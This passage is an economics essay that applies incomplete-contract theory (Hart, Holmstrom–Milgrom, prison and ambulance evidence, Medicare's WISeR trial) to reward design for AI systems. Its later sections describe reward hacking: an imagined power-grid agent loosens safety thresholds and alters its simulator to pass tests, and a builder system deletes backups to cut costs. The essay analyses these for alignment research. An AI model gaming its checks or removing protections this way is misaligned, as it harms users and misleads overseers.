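If quality lowers running costs, the combined contract is still better, because the savings provide part of the incentive and the government can rely less on a noisy bonus. If quality raises running costs, separate contracts are better, even where the two were equal without a measure of quality. With $v=w=0.5$ and $g=-0.4$, for example, a separate builder chooses a quality of 0.5 and a combined contractor only 0.3. The government could close the gap by raising the bonus to 0.7, but it would have to pay the contractor for the additional risk.

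Two other models that Iossa and Martimort summarise support a similar conclusion. Bennett and Iossa (2006) consider improvements that the parties cannot describe in advance but can verify later, and must bargain over. A builder may hold back if he expects to lose much of the gain in the bargaining. Combining the jobs reduces this problem when a better building is cheaper to run, but can worsen it when a better building costs more to run. Martimort and Pouyet (2008) let the contract depend on both quality and running costs, and find that combining the jobs makes good incentives cheaper to provide if quality lowers those costs. They also find that whether one party does both jobs matters more than who owns the building.

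In the booking service, careful data storage lowers running costs, while backups and input checks raise them. A combined reward therefore improves the storage but weakens the protections. A company that can score only one of them should know whether the other raises or lowers its running costs.

Hoppe and Schmitz model a government that can observe the builder's effort only through an unreliable signal. The builder can work on an innovative design that makes later changes to the service cheaper. With separate contracts, the government pays a bonus when the signal is good, but it cannot fine the builder when the signal is bad.

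Suppose the effort costs the builder 100,000 dollars and the signal is right 90% of the time. A bonus of 125,000 is just enough to make him work, because working raises his chance of getting it from 10% to 90%. He then receives 112,500 on average, so the government pays 12,500 more than the effort costs. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, the bonus has to be 500,000, and the average payment rises to 300,000.

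A combined contractor has another reason to innovate, because after developing an innovative design it can investigate what future changes will cost and use this knowledge to get a better price from the government. The investigation is wasteful, since whoever runs the service would learn the costs anyway. Hoppe and Schmitz find that the government prefers the combined contract when the signal of the builder's effort is poor and separate contracts when it is precise. This agrees with Hart's rule, since a precise signal has much the same effect as a well-specified building.

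### Faster ambulances and more deaths

Public contracts often reward the parts of a service that are easy to verify. In *The Theory of Incentives Applied to the Transport Sector*, Iossa and Martimort (2009) recommend targets with bonuses and penalties for these parts, such as train punctuality, crash rates and asphalt quality.

Ambulance contracts in Stockholm County had targets of this kind. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared the private firms that held these contracts with the public provider between 2009 and 2016. The private firms won five-year contracts at auction and received an essentially fixed payment, so they kept nearly everything they saved. The county could fine a firm if a crew took more than 90 seconds to set off for an emergency or lacked a specialist nurse, or if an ambulance was out of service without a replacement,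 but no fine depended on patients' health outcomes.

Patients could not choose their ambulance, and dispatchers usually sent the nearest one, regardless of who owned it. Knutsson and Tyrefors compared patients who had called from the same small area, about 190 by 140 metres, where chance largely decided which provider came. Their results are therefore much more convincing than a simple comparison of patients served by public and private ambulances.

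The private crews did better on what the contracts measured. They responded 8% faster and reached the patient 7% faster. But their patients' mortality within three years was 0.42 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 31%. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this came to about 420 additional deaths for each year of the contracts. By a conservative estimate, the lost years of healthy life were worth a quarter of the county's total ambulance spending, considerably more than the county saved by using private firms.

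The private crews judged their patients to be less ill and left 32% more of them at home. They also identified fewer cases of heart and vascular disease, but there was no difference for cardiac arrest, which is hard to misdiagnose. The firms had no direct financial reason to leave patients at home, because they were not paid by the trip. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the firms saved money on staff instead, and they find signs of longer hours, more temporary workers and less training. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on deaths, because some of the staffing differences are estimated too imprecisely to be conclusive.

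The study compares private with public providers, so it doesn't test combined against separate contracts. It is closer to the example of the builder with two shortcuts. The county charged firms for slow departures but not for poor medical judgement, and the firms did well on speed but badly on judgement.

Measuring deaths instead would have been difficult. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison needs nearly 100,000 patients on each side to distinguish a mortality rate of 31.42% from one of 31% with reasonable confidence. The county's ambulances answered 145,000 calls in 2010, so it could have collected enough cases in a year or two, but it would then have had to wait three more years to count the deaths. By then, a five-year contract would have been almost over. The county could have used the records to decide which providers to avoid in the next auction, but not to influence much of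 the current contract. Mortality was already higher on the first day, so an earlier measure might have helped, though Knutsson and Tyrefors did not test one.

Results elsewhere have been better for private firms. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite research that found lower mortality in private Swedish nursing homes than in public ones, and other research that found for-profit German hospitals no worse for common diagnoses. They suggest this may be because people can choose their nursing home or hospital. A firm that loses customers when it treats them badly already loses revenue for some of the harm it does.

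Stockholm has since changed its requirements for ambulance firms. Tyrefors leads a follow-up project, IFN's *Procure Better*, to find out whether stricter contracts can solve the problem or whether some services are unsuitable for private firms.

### Paying technology companies to refuse treatments

In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial that pays technology companies out of the spending they prevent. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), it covers six states and will run until the end of 2031. The companies use tools such as AI to check whether treatments meet Medicare's existing rules. CMS chose treatments it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and knee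 arthroscopy for arthritis, and excluded emergencies.

A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Under the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS bases the company's earnings on the requests and claims it refuses, with no payment for approvals. For a refused request, CMS starts from the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in that region. For a refused claim, it starts from the amount Medicare would have paid. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the accuracy and speed of the company's decisions.

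A company paid a flat fee for each review would, like Hart's separately paid builder, gain nothing from savings at the next stage. WISeR rewards the company for those savings and relies on several protections to discourage wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. The company is paid only once for each patient and treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it gets nothing if the refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

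Appeals work like random inspection, but with a weak penalty. When a patient wins, the company loses its payment for that case and what it spent handling it. This is like making the builder give back only what he saved whenever an inspector finds a fence. The company can still profit on average from wrongful refusals unless nearly all of them lead to successful appeals, so much of the deterrence has to come from the adjustment for accuracy.

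The quality adjustment may be too small to deter wrongful refusals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the trial and found in CMS's reporting guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. If a company correctly refused 1,000 requests of equal value and its wrongful refusals cost it the full 10%, it would still earn more overall once 112 of those wrongful refusals survived appeal. After its score reached the minimum, further mistakes would not reduce its payments any more through this adjustment. The threat of removal could still deter the company, but how strongly depends on what the audits find and how CMS responds. Stockholm's contracts similarly capped fines at 3% of a contract's value.

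HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before the trial and during its first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that treatments without the new requirement did not change significantly, so the trial probably caused the drop.

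As Neprash points out, the study cannot show whether patients lost wasteful treatments or necessary ones. The same fall could occur whether a company refused only wasteful treatments or refused necessary ones too.

Other figures are concerning but don't settle the question. EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its performance. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, though EFF is a critic of the programme. High refusal rates could also mean that CMS picked treatments with a lot of waste.

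Reversals are more informative. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after a physician's review. If so, well over half of the requests not approved at first were approved later. The review may have caught many mistakes before they did lasting harm, but the patients still had to wait. The figures cover only a short period in one state.

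CMS holds the data that could show how well its protections work. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports that members of Congress asked the agency for refusal rates and for figures on appeals and overturned decisions. They also asked when it would share the findings of its first audit, and complained that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data. The audit matters most, because appeal figures leave out patients who gave up after a refusal.

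## Can a smaller reward for savings, or required approval, work better than separation?

Hart's two contracts give the builder either all of the savings in running costs or none. A government could also give him part of the savings, such as a third, or let him share in them but require its consent before he changes anything the contract leaves open. It would not have to measure the harm for either option.

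### Paying the builder a third of what he saves

In the invented prison example, productive effort $i$ adds $2\sqrt{i}$ to the benefit and saves the same amount in running costs. The shortcut $e$ saves $3e-e^2$ and does harm of $\theta e$. If the weight on savings is $w$, the builder maximises

$$w\left[2\sqrt{i}+3e-e^2\right]-i-e$$

He does best where

$$i=w^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad e=\frac{3-1/w}{2}$$

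with $e=0$ if $w$ is 1/3 or less. At a weight of exactly 1/3, the first unit of the shortcut saves 3, the builder receives 1 of that, and the unit costs him 1, so he has no reason to start. His productive effort is only 1/9, but it still adds $4\sqrt{i}-i$, or about 1.22, to the total. Since he doesn't build the fence, the result is the same whatever $\theta$ is.

| Weight, $w$ | Productive effort | Shortcut | Total if θ = 2.5 | Total if θ = 3 | Total if θ = 6 |
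|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.91 | −1.59 |
| 1 (combined) | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

A weight of 1/3 is always better than separate contracts. It is also better than the full combined contract once $\theta$ exceeds about 2.78, where $4-\theta$ falls below 1.22. To choose this weight, the government must know how much the first unit of the shortcut saves, but it needs only a rough idea of the harm.

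However, reducing the weight slightly can make things worse. With $\theta=3$, lowering the weight from 1 to 3/4 reduces the total from 1.00 to 0.91, because the builder cuts his productive effort by almost half but still uses most of the shortcut. In this example, the best weight is always either 1/3 or 1.

Where the government can measure some of the harm, charging for it works much better than a smaller reward for savings. With $\theta=6$, charging the builder for a third of the harm produced a total of 3, because the charge made only the shortcut less profitable. A smaller weight on savings makes productive effort less profitable too. To pay out a share of the savings, the government must also be able to prove the running costs. Hart assumes that it can't, but a designer who trains an AI system usually has a log of the costs.

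### When the shortcut pays better than good work

The builder gives up the shortcut at a weight of 1/3 because its first dollar saves only three dollars. If the first dollar saved a hundred, the government would have to lower the weight to 1/100, and very little productive effort would be left. If there were no limit on what the first small step could save, the builder would use the shortcut to some extent at any positive weight.

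The prison example is also favourable because the first bits of productive effort save a lot per dollar spent, so even a small weight on savings produces some of that effort. In the booking service, however, removing the backups and input checks costs 1,000 dollars and saves 15,000, so the builder gains from it at any weight above 1/15. Careful storage design costs 5,000 and saves 20,000, so the builder gains from it only at a weight above 1/4. If the company sets the weight at 1/5, the builder skips the careful design and still removes the protections. Total value then falls by 26,000 dollars, compared with 1,000 under the full combined reward and nothing under separate rewards.

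Here the builder makes each change completely or not at all, so a smaller weight on savings improves on both the full combined reward and separate rewards only if the builder drops the shortcut before the good work as the weight falls. Someone who can't tell which the builder would drop first has little reason to prefer a low weight to no weight. If the builder can do more or less of each, a smaller weight can also help by reducing the shortcut without stopping it, as long as the harm avoided outweighs the savings and good work lost.

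In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) characterises performance measures by their distortion and risk. Roughly, a measure is distorted if the actions that improve it are not the ones that create value, and risky if factors outside the worker's control also affect it. Running costs can be a low-risk measure and still be badly distorted.

For an invented example, suppose that each unit of careful design and each unit of corner-cutting saves 1. Careful design adds 2 per unit to total value, counting the saving, while corner-cutting takes away 1. If $a$ units of either cost the builder $a^2/2$ in effort, he chooses $w$ units of each, and the total is

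$$2w-w-w^2=w-w^2$$

The best weight is 1/2, which gives a total of 1/4, while the full weight gives zero. If corner-cutting took away 2 per unit instead of 1, the total would be $-w^2$ and the best weight would be zero, even with perfectly accurate accounts. No positive weight stops the corner-cutting here, because the first small amount of it takes almost no effort.

### Work that the measure leaves out

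In Hart's model, the shortcut itself does the harm. A reward for measured results can also do harm by drawing effort away from work that isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics worry that these teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills that are tested.

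Suppose that a teacher divides her effort between tested skills and other skills that nobody can measure. Her pay rises by $\alpha$ for each point of tested performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate as

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-\dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on tested and untested skills. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort on untested skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit on tested ones. The denominator lowers the rate when test scores are noisy (a large $\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk (a large $r$), because she then needs more pay to accept an uncertain income.

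In an invented example, the scores have no noise, $B_1=3$ and $B_2=4$. If teaching to the test took nothing away from other teaching, the best rate would be 3. If each extra unit displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best rate falls to 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −1, which means paying teachers for low scores. Teachers could produce low scores without any effort, so the best practical rate is zero. If working on tested skills instead makes the other teaching easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the rate should be higher.

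Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where any bonus is a mistake. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. If the contractor finds both kinds of work equally tiring, even a small bonus for finishing on time leads him to put all his effort into meeting the deadline. The homeowner should therefore pay a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

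This result depends on people doing some work without a bonus and being willing to divide it as the employer wishes. A contractor who did nothing without a bonus would be useless on a fixed wage. Hart's builder under separate contracts is close to that case, so a weight of zero does more harm in Hart's model than in the model behind this result.

Some firms seem to adjust their incentives in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on fast-food chains such as McDonald's, which owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's future value, so he loses money if he ruins the restaurant to raise this year's sales, while a manager given the same reward for sales would not bear that loss. The pattern is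 consistent with the theory, though it can't rule out other explanations for the difference in pay.

### Grouping tasks by how well they can be measured

An employer with two workers can give each a different strength of incentive. In a model with two equally able workers and many small tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The employer can then reward the easily measured work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should have weaker incentives and a lighter load. Only one worker should be responsible for each task, because if two were, both would need compensation for the risk.

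This differs from Hart's way of separating rewards, which divides the work by stage. In the booking service, one system could choose the number of servers and earn a large share of the savings, while another looked after the backups and input checks and earned nothing for saving money. The company would have to prevent the cost-cutting system from changing the protections, because otherwise that system could delete them. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to split up jobs. A worker who is making something can always work faster and less carefully, and nobody can assign the speed to one person and the care to another.

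They also treat restrictions as a substitute for incentives. Many offices ban personal telephone calls during working hours, since a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of, say, 2% of the working day. In their model, an employer should restrict workers more when their main work is hard to measure and reward. They suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to this difficulty.

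They find that workers with strong incentives should have more freedom, but this doesn't apply to shortcuts. A salesperson on a high commission makes fewer personal calls because each one means fewer sales, but a builder with a large share of the savings has more reason to use a shortcut, so he needs tighter restrictions. Banning a shortcut requires someone to think of it beforehand, and a government that had thought of the electric fence could have excluded it in the contract. A general requirement to ask first also covers changes that nobody expected.

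### A manager who has to ask

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, compare a private contractor who owns a prison with a public employee who manages it for the government. In their model the owner has the right to decide about any change that the contract doesn't cover. The manager can look for ways to cut costs, $e$, and for ways to improve quality, $i$. The benefit to society and the running cost are

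$$B=B_0-b(e)+\beta(i)\qquad\qquad C=C_0-c(e)$$

where $b$ is the harm from the cuts, $c$ is the saving, and $\beta$ is the value of the improvements after their own costs. Both sides can see all of these, but neither can prove them in court. They bargain when an idea comes up, and divide the gain equally.

In the ideal case, the manager would work on each until the last dollar of effort brought one dollar of net benefit:

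$$c'(e^*)-b'(e^*)=1\qquad\qquad \beta'(i^*)=1$$

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm. To be paid for an improvement he needs a new agreement with the government, which gives him half of its value. He therefore chooses

$$c'(e_M)=1\qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\beta'(i_M)=1$$

Proposition 1 follows directly: the private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

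The public employee needs consent for both kinds of change. The government agrees to a cut only if the saving exceeds the harm, and the two then bargain over what is left, so the harm reduces what the employee can earn from the cut. His position is weaker because the government can learn part of his idea and replace him. Write $\lambda$ for the fraction of an idea's value that requires his participation. He chooses

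$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left[c'(e_G)-b'(e_G)\right]=1\qquad\qquad \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta'(i_G)=1$$

Under Proposition 2, the employee puts too little work into both cutting costs and improving quality. He puts less work into quality than the private owner does, unless he is irreplaceable ($\lambda=1$), in which case they put in the same amount.

For an invented example, let $c(e)=4\sqrt{e}$ and $\beta(i)=4\sqrt{i}$, and suppose that every cut destroys a fixed share of what it saves. The gains over a basic prison are then:

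| Share of savings lost in harm | Private owner | Irreplaceable employee | Employee with λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 2.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 3.03 | 1.77 |

Government approval is better when the harm exceeds a third of the savings if the employee is irreplaceable, or about 63% of the savings if $\lambda$ is 1/2. Proposition 4 covers the case where the harm nearly cancels the savings. Public ownership is then better if the employee is hard to replace or quality improvements matter little. If neither condition holds, the loss from the employee's weak incentive to improve quality may exceed the loss from the private owner's cuts.

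Hart and colleagues assume that each cut saves at least as much as the harm it does, before counting the manager's effort. They explicitly exclude cuts that do more damage than they save, and give a failure to train prison guards as a possible example, though they add that such cases are easy to analyse. Hart's later model, from 2003, is about a shortcut that isn't worth even the first dollar spent on it.

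Approval works even better for those cases, because the government simply refuses, and a manager who expects a refusal doesn't waste effort on the idea. Suppose that the builder of the prison with the fence had to ask for consent to every change and share the gains as the public employee does. With $\theta$ above 2, he could never earn back the cost of the fence. His productive effort would be $\lambda^2$, for a total of

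$$4\lambda-\lambda^2$$

Under required approval, an irreplaceable builder would produce 3, far more than the 1.22 from a smaller weight on savings, while a builder with $\lambda=1/3$ would produce exactly 1.22. Approval can do better because it blocks the fence without reducing the reward for good design, as long as the government still pays well for good ideas. In this model, an overseer who gives little in return for ideas receives few of them.

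### What the approver has to see

Approval suits harm that people can see but can't score. The government cannot write $b(e)$ into a contract, but it can judge whether the saving from a proposed cut justifies the harm. In the booking service, a manager who reads twenty of the canned replies can refuse to replace the help desk, although she couldn't turn her judgement into a dependable score. Stepwise approval in AI training depends on a similar ability to judge a proposed action before its results are known.

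Approval doesn't help with unseen harm. If the manager thinks the input checks are unnecessary code, she will agree to remove them, and the system will gain from proposing it. Approval also works only if the overseer hears about every relevant change. Hart and colleagues assume this in their model, where both sides can observe everything that matters.

Required approval can also fail because of the approver's own interests. Hart and colleagues first state their propositions for a government that acts in the public interest, then consider politicians who take bribes or reward their supporters. A corrupt politician prefers to privatise because he can extract a larger bribe from a future owner, who expects secure profits, than from an employee whom the government can replace. A politician who wants to give jobs to supporters prefers to keep the work in public hands, even if privatising would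 be better.

### Sharing costs with a private owner

A smaller weight on savings and public ownership both restrain cuts, so a government might prefer to keep the private owner and pay part of his costs. Hart and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody can prove the costs. Dalen and Moen drop that assumption in *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*, and find that when the government shares costs with the private firm, the firm has less incentive to save money by lowering quality.

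A smaller reward for savings also makes waste cheaper for the firm. In Dalen and Moen's model, the manager can spend the firm's money on perks for himself. If the firm bears only a third of its costs, a perk that costs 300 dollars reduces its profit by 100. A government that owns the firm can watch the manager's spending more closely. Dalen and Moen conclude that public ownership is still preferable if the loss of quality is important.

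A trained system can be wasteful even if it has no preference for perks. The coding agent that Li and colleagues trained without efficiency terms used far more tokens than before. A low weight on savings can therefore mean paying for repeated tool calls and other waste, as well as for protections that users want. If the reward barely counts waste that an overseer can see, she has to look for it herself.

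### Private prisons in practice

American evidence from the 1990s suggests that private prisons were cheaper than public ones, but is little help in judging whether they were worse. According to Hart and colleagues, they cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner. Public guards earned roughly 15% more than private ones, and labour made up about two thirds of the cost, so the wage gap accounts for the whole difference. The saving came partly from avoiding the union premium and partly from hiring less qualified staff, and only the second is clearly a possible shortcut.

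A Tennessee government report compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 in the public ones. It also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state played down these figures because the prisons may have reported incidents differently, and it rated all three very highly. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico found better quality in the private one.

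A clearer failure occurred at an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. Its operator, ESMOR, had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired former warehouse guards, and when detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements, so some of the blame belongs to poor enforcement rather than gaps in the contract. Hart and colleagues judge from this patchy evidence that prisons come close to meeting the conditions of Proposition 4, and they advise particularly against privatising maximum-security prisons.

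*Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) provides much stronger evidence on time served and recidivism. Mukherjee studied 26,593 prison sentences in Mississippi that began between 1996 and 2004. Inmates in private prisons differed from those in public ones, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. She therefore used the opening, expansion and closing of private prisons, which changed an inmate's chance of going to one for reasons plausibly unrelated to the inmate.

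She estimates that inmates sent to private prisons served about 90 extra days, or 4.8% of the average sentence. The extra days used up half the saving the state expected from private contracting.

The effect on reoffending is uncertain. About 25% of inmates committed another felony within three years of release. Private prison raised this rate by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 9.1. The study therefore neither confirms nor rules out substantially worse rehabilitation.

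The model of a harmful cost cut doesn't fit the extra days very well. Mississippi paid private prisons for each occupied bed, so an operator earned more when inmates stayed longer, even if it cut no costs. Harsh conditions or fewer guards could have lengthened the stays as a side effect of saving money, but Mukherjee can't separate this effect from that of the incentive to keep beds full. Her results show how a payment rule can go wrong, but they don't establish whether $b$ is close to $c$ in prisons.

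The prison evidence also gives reason to doubt that required approval works better. Most inmates left early with the approval of a parole board. Its five members, all state employees, had to vote unanimously and used the same process for private and public prisons. The board gives heavy weight to infractions, which are formal reports of misconduct. In private prisons 46% of inmates received at least one, compared with 18% in public prisons. After Mukherjee accounted for the recorded differences between inmates, a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points remained. This estimate is less reliable than the one for time served, because the infraction records begin in 2000, after most of the private prisons had opened.

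The private guards may have invented or exaggerated infractions, but they may also have recorded more of what happened, or worked in prisons where conditions led to more misconduct. In any case, the board based its decisions partly on reports from a company that earned money for each day it kept an inmate. A board with its own source of information would be harder to mislead. The 1990 contract for a private prison in Tennessee required three government employees to be stationed there permanently, partly to review disciplinary reports. Officials also worked on site in New Jersey, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them.

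## Does the contract model hold for a trained AI system?

Hart's builder works for money, whereas a trained system neither earns nor spends any. But it resembles the builder in that someone has decided what counts toward its reward and has left things out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield build on this resemblance by taking the reasons economists give for gaps in contracts and looking for a counterpart to each in reward design. Some gaps are oversights, but others are deliberate. People may leave a term open because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later, and designers likewise release systems with rough rewards that they plan to revise. People may also keep quiet about a gap for strategic reasons, but the two find this harder to apply to reward design because nobody bargains with a machine over its reward. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable,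 so designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes itself, fairly, as mostly a conceptual framework. It takes three lessons from economics and law but doesn't model training, and the lessons don't all support the same kind of reward.

### Selling the firm to the agent

If an agent makes the most important decisions that a contract can't cover, economists may recommend selling him the firm. He pays a lump sum and keeps everything the firm earns afterwards, so he has every reason to make good decisions. This works perfectly only if he doesn't mind risk and can afford the price. Neither condition is an obstacle for a trained system, because its training maximises average reward and it pays no price.

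For an AI system, "selling the firm" means basing the reward on the final results of the whole activity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a system that labels photographs on a social network, and ask whether its reward should also include the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in recruiting staff and bad publicity. Google's software had labelled Black people as gorillas, which they think probably hurt the company on all of these measures.

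This is an argument for a very broad combined reward, but an owner responds only to the harm he bears himself. In the booking service, removing the backups and input checks earns the builder 14,000 dollars under the combined reward and costs users 40,000. Some customers leave after a theft or a loss of data, so the company could add lost business to the reward. The builder would still remove the protections unless the lost business came to at least 35% of the users' losses. Broad results are also hard to learn from. One offensive label has a tiny effect on a company's yearly revenue, and training would need very many examples to connect the two.

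### Measurable results that should earn nothing

The second lesson, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on teachers and test scores, is that it can be best to pay little or nothing for a result that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add an example from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair and the mechanics then mislead customers about which repairs they need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that, for a self-driving car, an unreliable reward for considerate driving may not have much effect unless the reward for speed is weakened.

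For savings, this lesson favours separate rewards, or at least a low weight on savings, as long as the unrewarded work still gets done. A teacher may encourage curiosity without a bonus, but nothing teaches a self-driving car trained from scratch to drive considerately if the reward doesn't include it. A language model is closer to the teacher because it starts with habits from earlier training, and a reward that leaves out costs puts less pressure on those habits.

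### The vase in the way

Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room is empty during training, but later a vase stands in the robot's path. The robot knocks it over because the reward contains no term for vases, though a person with the same contract would walk around it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference through implied terms. The person knows that the employer could charge her for the vase or dismiss her, and that other people would blame her. She may also feel guilty. She can also work out when the unwritten rule doesn't apply, for example if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need. Hart's model leaves out such terms, so it may exaggerate how readily a human builder takes a shortcut, but it doesn't exaggerate this for a robot trained on boxes alone.

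Where implied terms are missing, the case for separate rewards is stronger, because nothing else stops the system from saving costs in harmful ways. Language models fall somewhere between having implied terms and lacking them. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) point out that these models absorb many signals about norms, mostly Western ones, from their training text. They propose developing this ability further but leave the technical details to later work. They also warn against taking the contract comparison too literally, because it suggests two clearly defined parties and a gap for experts to fill, when people may disagree about what belongs in the reward.

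### Where contractors and trained systems differ

*The system needs no wage.* A government that rewards a builder has to pay more when the signal of good work is unreliable, as in the example based on Hoppe and Schmitz's model. Reward points cost nothing, and a policy needs no compensation for risk. A designer can therefore attach a large bonus to the same poor signal, although noise makes training slower. Savings in running costs were valuable to the government partly because they replaced such expensive bonuses. Combined rewards lose that advantage when bonuses are free, so separate rewards look better, provided that some signal of good work exists.

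Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen defend the opposite assumption, that AI agents maximise the user's payment minus the cost of the task. They argue that the agents' providers do so, and that an agent may take over its provider's goals through design or training. They acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. The assumption fits the case of a customer buying an AI service, because the provider keeps what it saves. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a model by Saig and colleagues in which a provider can secretly substitute cheaper computing for a better model. Hart's analysis applies to that provider with little change, but we can't infer from it what the provider's training rewards.

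*Costs count only if the reward includes them.* Hart's separate builder neglects good design because he pays for it himself. For an AI builder, whoever sets the reward can leave out the cost of the build, so that careful storage design no longer lowers the builder's score. Even a small bonus is then enough to encourage good design. This also favours separate rewards, although the builder can waste effort when the reward leaves out its cost.

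Under a combined reward, leaving out the cost of effort is dangerous. In the prison example, a low weight on savings stopped the builder from using the shortcut only because he paid for it himself. For a trained system, let $w$ be the weight on savings and $k$ the charge for each unit of effort. It maximises

$$w\left[2\sqrt{i}+3e-e^2\right]-k(i+e)$$

and only the ratio $w/k$ affects its choice. The shortcut disappears when this ratio is 1/3 or less. If $k$ is zero, any positive weight on savings, however small, leads the system to raise the shortcut to 1.5, where the savings are highest.

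*The designer can choose any weight or penalty.* A builder's fine is limited by what he can pay, and a court has to agree that he owes it. The designer of an AI system can subtract a million points for a missing backup, so even rare tests could deter the system. Where the harm can be scored, this favours a combined reward with a heavy penalty.

However, a contractor can read about a fine and avoid it from the first day, while a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has to receive a penalty to learn from it. If a test catches a shortcut once in 10,000 attempts and the system takes the shortcut 1,000 times during training, there is about a 90% chance that it never receives the penalty. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive for an AI agent only if the agent's policy can act on it, and that researchers should measure this rather than assume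 it.

A penalty also has no effect once the system's rewards have stopped. In an example from *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an AI assistant estimates that a dissatisfied user will leave. A highly disruptive answer can keep harming the user after they leave, but the assistant's reward no longer counts that harm. Finally, only whoever trains the system has this freedom over its reward. In the main model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a firm decides how much work to give an AI agent but cannot change the agent's reward rule.

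*Training reinforces only the shortcuts that the system finds.* Hart's builder knows every option from the start. A policy that never tries to delete the backups is never rewarded for deleting them, so a combined reward is safer for a weak system or one with few possible actions. This protection weakens as systems improve. The same limited exploration also makes the system less likely to discover good designs.

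*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an extreme version of this. In the paper's model, random or simple behaviour is safe, while a very capable system that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. The paper's example is an imagined coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can forbid any such trick after noticing it, but there are too many to list in advance.

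They also prove that a sufficiently limited system can do better than no system at all, even with a poor reward. The proof shows that a suitable limit and reward exist, but not how to find them. The catastrophe result assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others or, in a second version, about the value of outcomes outside its group. Real systems can generalise more than that, so the result is better evidence that capability matters than evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

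*The system may have no future contracts to win.* In the laboratory experiment, builders with separate contracts often did good work because they hoped the government would hire them again. Training usually scores each attempt by itself, so a separately rewarded system lacks this incentive. This favours combined rewards, unless the designer makes later rewards depend on earlier work.

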